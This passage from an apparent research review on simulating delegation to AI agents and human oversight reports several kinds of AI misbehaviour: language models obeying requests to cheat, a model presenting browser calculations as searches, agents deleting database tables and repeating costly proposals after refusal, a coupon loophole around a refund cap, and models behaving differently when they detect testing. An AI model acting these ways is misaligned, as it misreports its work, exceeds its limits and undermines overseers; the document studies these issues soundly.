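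| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose one of three example datasets to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty varied with the method in almost the same way. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. People who turn a dial towards profit never have to spell out the lie, as they would if they wrote a rule that a two should become a six.

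The percentages partly reflect how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time. With three datasets, the figure would have been 33%. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

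The dial resembles a stated target. Simulations usually take the target as given, but a manager has to write it, and the format may affect what the manager asks for. If a refund desk replaces detailed rules with a slider for net cost, some managers might push the slider further than they would go in written rules, and a simulation of the agent alone would not show this.

People asked for less cheating in ordinary written instructions than with the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the writers. This is close to the rate for explicit rules. Whether a person or a language model carried out the requests made a bigger difference. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied with about 95% of these requests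 in the die-roll task and 60% in a task about declaring taxable income. An explicit ban at the end of the user's message reduced the models' compliance the most. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and current ones could behave differently. The results about people will probably stay relevant for longer, although participants stood to gain only 25 cents by lying about the die.

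### How closely managers follow the theory

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested how people set limits for a better-informed worker. All 466 participants were people, who played the managers and the workers. Each pair had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, project A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, project C did the reverse, and project B gave each of them 80. The manager could either make the decision after receiving a message from the worker, or delegate it and forbid some of the projects.

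Different groups faced different chances of a conflict. In one part of the experiment, managers had to delegate and could choose only how many projects to allow.

| Chance of conflict | Allowed three projects | Allowed two | Allowed one | Best number in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66% | 29% | 5% | Three |
| 40% | 14% | 64% | 23% | Two |
| 60% | 13% | 45% | 42% | One |

Managers imposed tighter restrictions as their interests diverged from the workers', as the theory predicts. But at least a third of their choices were not the best available. If workers always chose the project that paid them most, managers would lose about 4% of the attainable payoff to these mistakes at the two lower conflict rates and at least 11% at the highest. At the highest rate, most managers left the worker too much freedom.

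When managers could choose whether to delegate, they delegated in 37%, 35% and 29% of cases as the chance of conflict rose, a trend that was not statistically significant. The theory had predicted no systematic relationship, because a manager who trusts the worker less can delegate just as often and forbid more projects. The result therefore doesn't show that managers ignored the conflict. The evidence that they did not behave optimally comes from the restrictions they chose.

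Theory can therefore help predict which way an organisation will move a limit, but the organisation may not find the best one. A simulator could draw each limit from a spread around the optimum, as in the table, which would favour policies that still work reasonably well when someone sets the limit too high. Even this spread may be too narrow for AI agents, because the managers in the experiment knew every payoff and the exact chance of a conflict.

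Being able to set a partial limit also made managers more willing to delegate. In later rounds, some groups had to choose between full delegation and none, and the share of managers who delegated was 15% at the middle conflict rate and 6% at the highest. When the same groups could restrict the worker, the shares were 35% and 29%. An organisation that only asks managers whether they would accept a fully autonomous agent may underestimate how much work they would give to a limited one.

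### Work that is easier to review

A principal can also specify what the agent must report. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared ordinary task descriptions with written contracts for coding agents. The contracts listed the files the agent could change, the commands it could run, the tests it had to pass and the evidence it had to return. They contained no payment or score, so they are closer to an autonomy limit with reporting duties than to a reward contract.

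The experiment had 64 runs on ten small programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Three instances of Sonnet 4.6 scored each result without knowing which kind of instruction the agent had received, for a total of 192 reviews. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about human reviewers.

Every run passed the hidden tests and no agent went outside its permitted files, with or without a contract, so the contracts could not make the work more correct. But with contracts, the average score for sufficient evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5, and it did not fall in any of the 30 matched comparisons. Only 7% of reports listed the changed files with reasons when there was no contract, compared with 93% when a contract required it. Runs with contracts used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer.

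Part of the gain in evidence follows from the study's design, since the contract asked for the material that the reviewers were scoring. More importantly, the study doesn't show whether that material would help a person reject bad work, because Schmalbach's reviewers never saw a failed task. They withheld clean acceptance from correct work in 14% of reviews without a contract and 7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

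*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing raters a mistaken model's judgment together with its evidence and reasoning cut their odds of a correct answer by about half. Showing the judgment alone had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A contract that makes reports more persuasive could therefore weaken oversight, so tests of such contracts need to include cases where the agent fails but documents its work well.

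### Rehearsing with an email agent

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let users work out an agent's limits in simulation before it contacted anyone. The agent organises university seminars by email. In the simulation, language models play the invited speakers, and weeks of correspondence pass in minutes. When a reply falls outside the agent's written policies, for example when a speaker asks to present by video, the agent stops and asks the user. The user's answer then becomes a rule for similar cases.

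Ten people used the system in a laboratory on two consecutive days. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 on a seven-point scale, and their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to 4.3. But comfort with automatic sending barely changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that the policies usually don't cover such emails. This suggests limiting the agent's autonomy by type of message, which an organiser might not have thought of before seeing the agent at work.

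Users may become more comfortable with an agent without getting better at judging when to trust it. After the first day, one participant planned to spend less time checking individual replies. That might be sensible if the agent is reliable, or it might be the start of carelessness. Long and colleagues didn't measure whether users would still notice a mistake. The participants' trust also depended on the agent stopping when it should. In a separate test of 100 replies, the agent's best method for deciding whether a reply needed the user's attention was right 93% of the time.

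Two doctoral students then used the system to organise three real events, over periods of 4 to 12 days. Each had first rehearsed for more than two hours with simulated versions of the people they planned to invite. Their policies worked for predictable situations, but real invitees behaved in ways the rehearsals hadn't covered, so the organisers had to keep revising the rules. One had to return to the simulation and insisted that the rehearsal couldn't be skipped. But neither organiser went live without rehearsing, so the deployments can't show how much it helped. Both organisers kept the right to approve every action, so the deployments tested the policies and email templates but not whether the agent would have stayed within its limits alone.

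### Missed errors and needless rejections

People often miss failures that produce no visible sign. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes caused a visible failure and sometimes introduced a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects but remained highly confident, usually because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem.

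An agent's good record can make this worse. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular AI users, people reported checking less after repeated successes and when they were short of time. One person became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. These are recollections, so they can't show how quickly checking declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in records of real code reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval of agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points and their detailed comments fell by 22%.

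A simulated approver needs separate acceptance rates for good and bad proposals. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports both for people who saw a model's two candidate answers to a question. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. If a clerk reviewed 1,000 refund decisions, 100 of them wrong, and accepted them at the same rates, she would stop 39 bad decisions and reject 207 good ones. A simulator that counted only the errors she caught would miss those 207 rejections. A real clerk would probably accept more of both, because the model in that analysis was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions, a much higher error rate than in this example.

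Rejecting correct advice can be a larger problem than over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice, and abandoned a correct answer because of wrong advice 1.7% of the time. The second figure rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Adding another AI to check the first could therefore mislead the human approver if both tend to make the same mistakes. Some managers in Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment were also too sceptical. At the lowest chance of conflict, they followed messages pointing to project C only about half the time, although following them always paid more on average.

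There is much less evidence on workload. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity C and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at the ℓ-th review is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\,\ell - C)\bigr).$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent. Escalating 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating every action let 57% through.

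This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and on the order of the reviews. Extra escalations do harm in this model only when routine actions come before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's attention. If the reviewer saw the actions with the highest risk scores first, each extra escalation would go to the end of the queue and could only help. An organisation might get more from sorting a daily batch of refunds by risk than from escalating fewer of them. Sorting is harder when an agent has to wait for each answer before continuing. Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions and calls for a study of real reviewers.

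### Putting a human approver into the simulator

A basic simulated approver would have one probability of rejecting a wrong decision and another of rejecting a right one. Both would depend on how visible the error is, how many cases the person has already reviewed that day and how long the agent has gone without an obvious failure. The probabilities should also vary between people. Turan had three language-model personas classify the same 125 actions, and the cautious one classified 45 as safe while the pragmatic one classified 87. Real colleagues may differ less, but simulating them all as an average reviewer would hide the risk of sending difficult cases to the most lenient person.

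A simulator also has to link the approver's errors to the agent's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A simulator that drew the two kinds of error independently, using only their average rates, could easily miss such a difference.

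*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) shows how much task difficulty could matter. In its simulations, over-reliance rose from about 2% on easy tasks to 38% on hard ones with a poor AI, but only to 16% with a good one. These figures come from assumed behaviour, so they are more useful for choosing what to measure than for setting the parameters.

An organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting known errors among the cases they check. With 50 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate near 50% with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This is enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 40%, but not to detect a modest decline during a shift. Planting errors too often would make reviewers unusually alert, but at one planted error in every 50 cases, the test would take 2,500 reviews.

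Ordinary logs can supplement the test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either could mean that people are paying less attention, though experienced reviewers may also be faster. If the data leave a range of plausible catch rates, the organisation can run every delegation policy across that range to find the rate at which the best policy changes. In the refund example, requiring the clerk to approve every claim above 100 euros is worthwhile for the smallest of those claims only if the clerk catches at least 60% of errors.

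Laboratory error rates need care because the participants may not resemble an organisation's staff. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which used decisions about tutoring, participants recruited online were wrong in 75.5% of the cases where the AI's label was wrong, and professional tutors in 66.0%. A simulator calibrated on the online participants would somewhat overstate the tutors' errors, but one that assumed professionals reliably catch mistakes would be much less accurate. The tasks may also differ from real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Participants in such studies often know that they are there to find errors, whereas a clerk also has to serve customers.

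Short experiments also can't show how supervisors change over time. The Amsterdam sessions lasted about two hours, and participants in the laboratory used DoubleAgents for two days. If staff become less informed, as Athey, Bryan and Gans predicted, a catch rate measured in the first week would overestimate the rate for the rest of the year.

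## Simulators built on company records

A refund desk that has run for a year has thousands of claims on file, along with what its staff or agent decided and often what each decision cost. An organisation can replay these cases under a different policy, or it can use the records to calibrate a simulator's parameters and then generate new cases. Either way, the records cover only what happened under the old policy, which limits the new policies the organisation can judge from them.

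### How replay estimates a new policy

The simplest replay works out what the new policy would have done with each recorded case and keeps the recorded result wherever the two policies agree. Averaging those results can mislead, because the old policy may have produced more matches among easy cases than among hard ones. Importance weighting corrects for this. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the standard estimate as

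$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

Here xᵢ is a recorded case, yᵢ the action taken and rᵢ the result. The old policy took that action with probability π₀, and the new policy would take it with probability π. A result counts for more if the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the action that led to it.

In an invented example, a shop randomly assigns claims of up to 50 euros to its agent or its staff, with smaller claims more likely to go to the agent. The shop wants to know how much the agent's errors would cost if the agent decided all these claims.

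| Claim size (euros) | Claims | Decided by the agent | Mean cost of its errors (euros) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 500 | 450 | 1.25 | 1/0.9 |
| 25 to 50 | 500 | 250 | 3.75 | 1/0.5 |

The plain average over the agent's 700 claims is 2.14 euros, which is too low because small claims are over-represented. The weighted estimate of 2.50 euros is correct. Claims that went to staff get a weight of zero because the new policy would never send them there.

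The method needs an old policy that chose its actions partly at random and a log that includes the probability of each choice. Many companies have neither, because their rules send every claim of a given size to the same place.

### The missing data for looser limits

Importance weighting also requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take, a condition known as full support. An autonomy limit breaks this condition by design. If the agent could refund only up to 50 euros, the log contains no autonomous refunds between 50 and 200 euros, which are the ones a 200-euro limit would add.

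The earlier refund example shows how badly this can go wrong. The shop received 1,000 claims a month, spread evenly up to 200 euros, and an agent told to close tickets paid 10% of the claims it decided in error. A cap of 50 euros costs the shop about 6,060 euros a month. If the shop uses the log from that cap to estimate the cost of a 200-euro cap, the 250 claims the agent decided get a weight of one and the 750 claims staff decided get a weight of zero. The estimate is 625 euros a month, but the true cost is 10,000. The shop would therefore expect the higher cap to cut its costs by about 90%, when it would raise them by 65%.

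Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the size of this bias equals the expected result of the actions missing from the log. The formula in effect gives each missing action a result of zero, so the missing refunds appear to cost nothing if the shop records costs. If it records benefits instead, the refunds appear to have no benefit, and the same log would make a looser limit look bad. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted every reward from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0. This doesn't change which action is best, but the policies learned with plain importance weighting became much worse.

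Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, but the shop can detect the problem by checking the average weight. With full support, the weights average about one. Any shortfall is an estimate of the share of the new policy's decisions that have no counterpart in the log. In the example the average weight is 0.25, so the log has no information on 75% of the new policy's decisions.

A common refinement adds a statistical model that predicts the missing results. According to *DOLCE* (2025), the bias then depends on the prediction errors for the missing actions. In the refund example, a model fitted to claims below 50 euros would predict well because the agent's error rate is the same for claims of every size. It would predict badly if forgers mostly submitted large claims, and no one could detect this from the log.

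Sachdeva and colleagues tested several responses on image-classification and credit-card data. Forbidding every unlogged action performed poorly, but considering only policies with a small share of unlogged actions performed well and didn't require a prediction model. For the shop, this would mean testing a cap of 60 euros before one of 200. Only 50 claims a month fall between 50 and 60 euros, and if the agent wrongly paid all of them, the shop would lose 2,750 euros a month.

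A fixed cap still provides some information near the threshold. Claims of 49 and 51 euros are probably alike, but the agent decided the first and staff the second, so the shop can compare their costs. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops an estimator from this idea and uses it to evaluate offering a coupon to more customers. Comparing claims near the cap is much less informative about claims of 150 euros. When the log lacks some actions, *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) adds live trials of them. If the shop let its agent decide a random 5% of claims above 50 euros, it would get about 38 such cases a month, each with a weight of 20, so the estimate would be noisy for some time.

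The shop can also test its agent on old claims that staff have already decided. It can then see what the agent would have done with a 150-euro claim without paying anybody, and use the staff decisions as an approximate answer key. This test doesn't show how customers would react to the agent. People might submit more false 150-euro claims once they learned that a machine paid them within seconds.

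### Tasks with many steps

Replay is easiest when a decision doesn't affect the next case. Dixon, for example, could replay historical market prices because one investor would hardly have moved them. Replay is harder for a coding agent because each command it runs changes what it sees next.

Importance weighting works poorly on such tasks because it multiplies one ratio for every step. Suppose the old agent had a 90% chance of choosing the new agent's action at each of 50 steps. Only about 0.5% of the recorded runs would match the new agent's actions at every step, and each would have a weight of 194. With a log of 1,000 runs, the estimate would be based on about five of them.

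*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a recorded run stops being relevant, using two small open-weight models on software-repair tasks. Gonuguntla stopped each run partway, rebuilt its files in a fresh environment and let the other model finish. In a control condition, the original model continued from the same point. After an early swap, the first action differed from the recording in about three-quarters of cases, and only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still applied. The control runs also diverged. One model departed from its own recording in more than 90% of runs, even with random sampling turned off, so part of the difference is noise from the software that runs the model.

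Gonuguntla then predicted the result of each swap by looking up how the second model did on the same task alone. These predictions missed all three actual successes and included two that didn't happen. Because there are only five such cases and the models solved at most 3% of tasks, the size of this problem for competent agents is unknown. A tighter autonomy limit would probably have a similar effect to a swap, because a blocked command also leads to steps that aren't in the log.

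### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI avoids most of this drift by replaying only one step. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The company takes a recent ChatGPT conversation, keeps everything up to a user's message, deletes the old model's reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then checks the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release, and the same grader later measures the true rate. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed their data to be used this way.

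According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI had results from both replay and its usual set of difficult prompts for 13 cases in which the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them, and the prompts in seven. But on average, replay was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, and that assumption was closer for nine of the 20 behaviours. Replay was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially,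 but an evaluator can't know beforehand which those will be.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates but often didn't. Much of the error therefore came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

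An agent with tools is harder to replay faithfully, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

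Realistic cases also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, which matters if, as Tian suggests, an agent has reasons to behave differently during tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

OpenAI varied the model, but a company with its own chat records could keep the same model and vary the target in its instructions. It could regenerate the same replies under "close tickets" and "keep net cost low" and count how often each version offers an undeserved refund. Regenerating single replies would teach the company little about how customers respond. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful benefit from simulating further turns, but they counted faults in single replies and did not measure whether disputes ended well.

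The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and most companies have far less data. A shop that replays 5,000 conversations without finding a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,700.

### Replaying proposals under different limits

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) replays an agent's proposed actions to compare autonomy limits directly. The limit is a risk budget. Before an action with side effects runs, software estimates how much more harm it could do than a safe alternative and adds a margin. If the budget covers this total, called a reserve, the software deducts it. Otherwise, the software substitutes the safe alternative, such as logging the request, or escalates to a person. Routine actions, such as issuing a small store credit, use none of the budget.

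Chen calls the resulting curve the Authority Frontier. It gives, for each budget B, the average share of proposed authority that the software lets through:

$$\rho(B) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{action } t \text{ runs}\}}{\sum_t w_t}\right],$$

where the weight w is larger for more consequential actions. The curve measures how much the agent may do and not whether doing it was useful.

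To trace the curve for a database agent, Chen let three models work without a limit and recorded 360 sequences of proposals. Chen then passed each sequence through the same software at several budgets. Because the proposals and the software's rules are fixed, any difference in the results comes from the budget.

| Budget | Mean loss (dollars) | Runs in which a table was deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | 0 | 0% |
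| 5,750 | 153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | 227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | 947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | 948 | 53% |

The loss quadruples between 6,250 and 6,500 because the reserve for deleting a table is about 6,400. A company that tested only budgets of 6,000 and 8,000 would see that the loss rises but not where, and might choose 7,000 as a compromise. At that budget the limit would prevent little of the loss, since the mean loss with no limit was about 1,075 dollars.

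This design also avoids the missing-data problem, because Chen recorded the proposals under no limit. A log made under one limit can be used to test tighter limits but not looser ones, because it lacks the additional actions that a looser limit would allow. An organisation that expects to compare limits should therefore record its agent's unrestricted proposals in a test environment where they can do no damage.

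Simulations with fixed proposals still don't show how an agent reacts to a refusal. In a live test with a low budget, the same three models each made between 1.0 and 2.4 further costly proposals, on average, after their first refusal. The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other. When the budget was large enough to allow deleting a table, two models deleted one in all five runs and the third did in two. Chen's replays of public customer-service records also couldn't distinguish escalating an action from blocking it, because the records don't include what a person would have decided.

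Chen's refund simulator has five invented scenarios and counts a loss for wrongly refusing a customer as well as for wrongly paying one. With no limit, the mean loss is $302. A fixed cap lets through 75% of the agent's authority with a loss of $287, while a risk budget of 700 lets through 77% with a loss of $147. The result favors budgets, but Chen reports only one cap, and a better one might have closed the gap. The smallest budgets have the lowest loss, $13, but let through only 20% of the authority. Chen included the loss for wrongful refusals so that blocking everything wouldn't look best, but it seems too small to do that. Adding the staff time that blocked refunds require would make the comparison more useful.

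One of Chen's stress tests found a loophole that applies to any cap on single refunds. A 500-dollar refund exceeded the budget, but ten 50-dollar coupons passed as routine and used none of it. Chen closed the loophole by adding up everything paid to one customer over a period and assessing the total against the budget before any of the payments are made.

### A call centre fitted to records from 1999

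Siddiqui and Perera go further than replay by using records to build a simulator that can generate new calls. In their benchmark, RehearsalBench, language models act as managers of a bank's contact centre. It tests how well they choose changes, such as using an AI voice agent, and predict the effects.

The simulator is a queue. Calls of each type arrive at random, at a rate that depends on the hour and day of the week. Each call has a handling time, and each caller has a patience, the longest they will wait before hanging up. A roster sets how many staff are on duty, and a routing rule assigns calls to them. Callers who hang up may call again, and answered calls may also lead to repeat contacts.

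Siddiqui and Perera estimated these quantities from one bank's records for January to June 1999, which come from an archive at the Technion in Israel. Patience takes the most care to estimate because the records show its full length only for callers who hang up. A caller who hangs up after 90 seconds was willing to wait 90 seconds, but one who gets an answer after 40 seconds would have waited longer, and we don't know how much longer. Using only the callers who hung up would underestimate patience. Siddiqui and Perera therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a survival analysis method that accounts for both groups.

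They validated the simulator on the same bank's records for July to December 1999 and on the consumer-loan line of a US bank for 2001 to 2003. In each test they supplied the recorded arrival times and staffing and compared the simulated waits and hang-ups with the real ones. They say the simulator met the criteria they had set in advance for reproducing aggregate outcomes, but they don't give the size of the errors. Because routing and service levels changed over time in the records, they drew both from ranges when generating the benchmark's 14 fictional banks.

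This validation covers ordinary call handling. No bank in the records had an AI voice agent, so its effects are assumptions. For a voice agent that resolves a share c of one type of call, the simulator makes two changes:

$$\lambda \to (1-c)\lambda, \qquad r \to r + \Delta r.$$

The arrival rate λ of calls to staff falls, and the probability r of a repeat contact changes. Staff take up to 90 seconds longer on calls that the voice agent fails to resolve. The share c lies between 14% and 36%, a range that Siddiqui and Perera attribute to a 2024 Gartner survey. The survey's headline figure of 14% is for issues resolved through self-service and may not be a good guide to voice agents.

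The simulator also assumes that the voice agent is equally likely to resolve short and long calls. Suppose half of all calls take staff two minutes and half take eight. A voice agent that resolves a random 30% of calls removes 30% of the work, but if that 30% consists only of short calls, it removes 12%. The simulator can account for some of this difference by setting a separate resolution rate for each type of call, but not when easy and hard calls belong to the same type. The Commonwealth Bank's misjudgment in 2025 may have involved this kind of difference.

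Such a simulator would represent a delegation policy through its effects on c and Δr. A tighter autonomy limit would lower the share of calls that the voice agent resolves, and a contract that pays for each resolved call might raise both that share and repeat contacts. Siddiqui and Perera don't vary limits or contracts. To do so, an organisation would first have to measure c and Δr under each policy.

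### Scoring plans and forecasts

In the first phase of each run, a model reads 26 weeks of management reports and chooses a plan. It can buy evidence first, such as a two-week simulated pilot for 15,000 dollars. Siddiqui and Perera add up the plan's staff costs, its other costs and the bank's stated cost for each repeat or lost contact. The plan's decision value is the percentage it saves compared with the total cost of changing nothing. If changing nothing costs 2 million dollars and the plan costs 1.88 million, the decision value is 6%. A plan that breaches the bank's minimum service level scores zero. Siddiqui and Perera test every alternative on the same 200 random sequences of calls, using the shared-draws technique described at the start of this reference.

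In the second phase, every model forecasts the effects of the same list of changes, whatever plan it chose. For each effect it gives an interval from l to u that should contain the simulated result y 80% of the time. The interval score is

$$IS = (u-l) + 10\,(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + 10\,(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\},$$

and lower is better. Suppose repeat contacts rise by 0.1 percentage points. A forecast of 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.2 for its width plus 3.0 for the miss. A vaguer forecast of 0 to 0.6 contains the result and scores only 0.6, so a model does better to admit uncertainty than to be precisely wrong.

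Ten models made 280 runs, two per model on each bank. Nine models completed enough runs to be ranked, and seven of them chose plans worth 5% to 7% of the cost of making no changes. GPT-6 Astra ranked first at 6.8% and cost $14 per run, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 6.5% at $2.47 per run. At one bank, the finance team had asked for a 10% payroll cut. Astra found that almost 16,000 weekday calls had arrived between 9 p.m. and midnight, when nobody was on duty. It moved existing staff hours to evenings and busy mornings and declined to promise the cut. The plan saved about $157,000 over 13 simulated weeks.

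Staffing changes like this appeared in at least 93% of the plans from every ranked model but one, and Astra never chose a voice agent. The savings are therefore mostly evidence about rosters, whose effects follow from the part of the simulator that Siddiqui and Perera checked against records, and much weaker evidence about AI deployments. The models were also poor at recognising when to change nothing. For two banks, no available plan reliably beat keeping things as they were, but no model explicitly recommended doing so. Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted plans that changed nothing in three of its four runs on those banks, but it rarely proposed changes for any bank, and most of its no-change plans were for banks where a change would have helped.

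On average, every model predicted the direction of each effect correctly, but all of them overstated several sizes.

| Change | Outcome | Models' mean forecasts | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI voice agent | Rise in repeat contacts (percentage points) | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Callbacks | Fall in mean wait (seconds) | 1.1 to 5.4 | 0.2 |
| AI assistance for staff | Fall in handling time (seconds) | 9.0 to 12.6 | 8.6 |

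The models' forecasts for repeat contacts are about five times the simulated effect. The simulated effect follows from an assumed Δr, not a real voice agent, so the models might be closer to the truth than the simulator. Siddiqui and Perera suspect that the information given to the models included exaggerated vendor material, but they haven't tested this, and they note that it explains overstated benefits better than an overstated harm.

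The error is also small in absolute terms. For every 10,000 calls, the models predicted roughly 50 extra repeat contacts and the simulator produced 10. The assumed share of calls that a voice agent resolves ranges from 14% to 36%, a difference of 2,200 calls per 10,000. That difference matters much more to a manager deciding how many jobs to keep.

### Do the rankings hold for real changes?

Siddiqui and Perera also asked 12 models to forecast the results of 33 changes that real organisations had made. Sixteen involved open-source software teams adopting AI coding tools, nine came from government contact centres, six from randomised workplace trials and two from the US bank. The models saw only information from before each change, with names, dates and quantities disguised. This mattered because, in an early check, at least one model identified the source of 37 of the 38 candidate changes.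 Siddiqui and Perera then tested whether the models already knew the results and excluded 29 pairings of a model with a change.

The models' ranking on these changes closely matched their ranking on the simulated banks, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. The same five models led both lists and the same three came last. Ranking models by benchmark score identified the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, compared with 67% for ranking them by price.

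The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, so the true agreement could be only moderate. Leaving out the two changes at the US bank lowers the correlation to 0.73, a surprisingly large effect for two changes out of 33. Siddiqui and Perera had already used that bank's records to validate the simulator. The models' scores on the real changes were also close together, and a test of whether they differed gave a p-value of 0.07. Siddiqui and Perera set the criteria for agreement before running the benchmark but settled the final list of 33 changes after its results were available.

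Part of the agreement may reflect how well calibrated each model's uncertainty is. The interval score rewards calibration in both settings, and models whose intervals contained the right share of simulated results tended to do the same for real ones. An organisation could use the benchmark to choose a model for forecasting, but it would still need to check the model's predicted effect sizes.

The comparison shows that the ranking of forecasters carried over from simulated banks to real organisations. It doesn't show that a plan worth 6% in the simulator would save a real contact centre anything, because no organisation carried out a model's plan. The comparison is also weak evidence that the simulator is realistic, because a good forecaster might come first on any reasonable set of forecasting questions, even if the simulated effects were the wrong size.

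Outsiders can't easily investigate this further. Siddiqui and Perera publish the models' results but keep the simulator, the scoring code and the fictional banks private to protect future tests. Siddiqui works for Afterflow, the company that hosts the published results. The original call records are available from the Technion, but they are more than 20 years old. Callers had fewer ways to help themselves online then, so the mix of calls and callers' patience have probably changed.

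A contact centre with its own records could test a queue model more directly by calibrating it only on the months before a past change, such as a new evening shift, and comparing its predictions with the records from the months after. Siddiqui and Perera had before-and-after records for two changes at the US bank, but used them to test the language models, not the simulator.

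## What happened when tested systems went into use

Siddiqui and Perera compared forecasts with real changes, but nobody carried out a plan that had been simulated. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, has come closer to a full test. In February 2025 it published a simulated vending-machine business, and by the end of March it was helping Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, run a real one. The model, the customers and the work all differed, so the comparison is not controlled, but it is still the clearest case of an agent doing roughly the same job in a simulator and in the world.

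### A vending machine whose customers never speak

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine with 12 slots, and charges it a daily fee of 2 dollars. The agent looks for products online, emails wholesalers and sends a second agent to restock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, counted as cash plus unsold stock at the price the agent paid.

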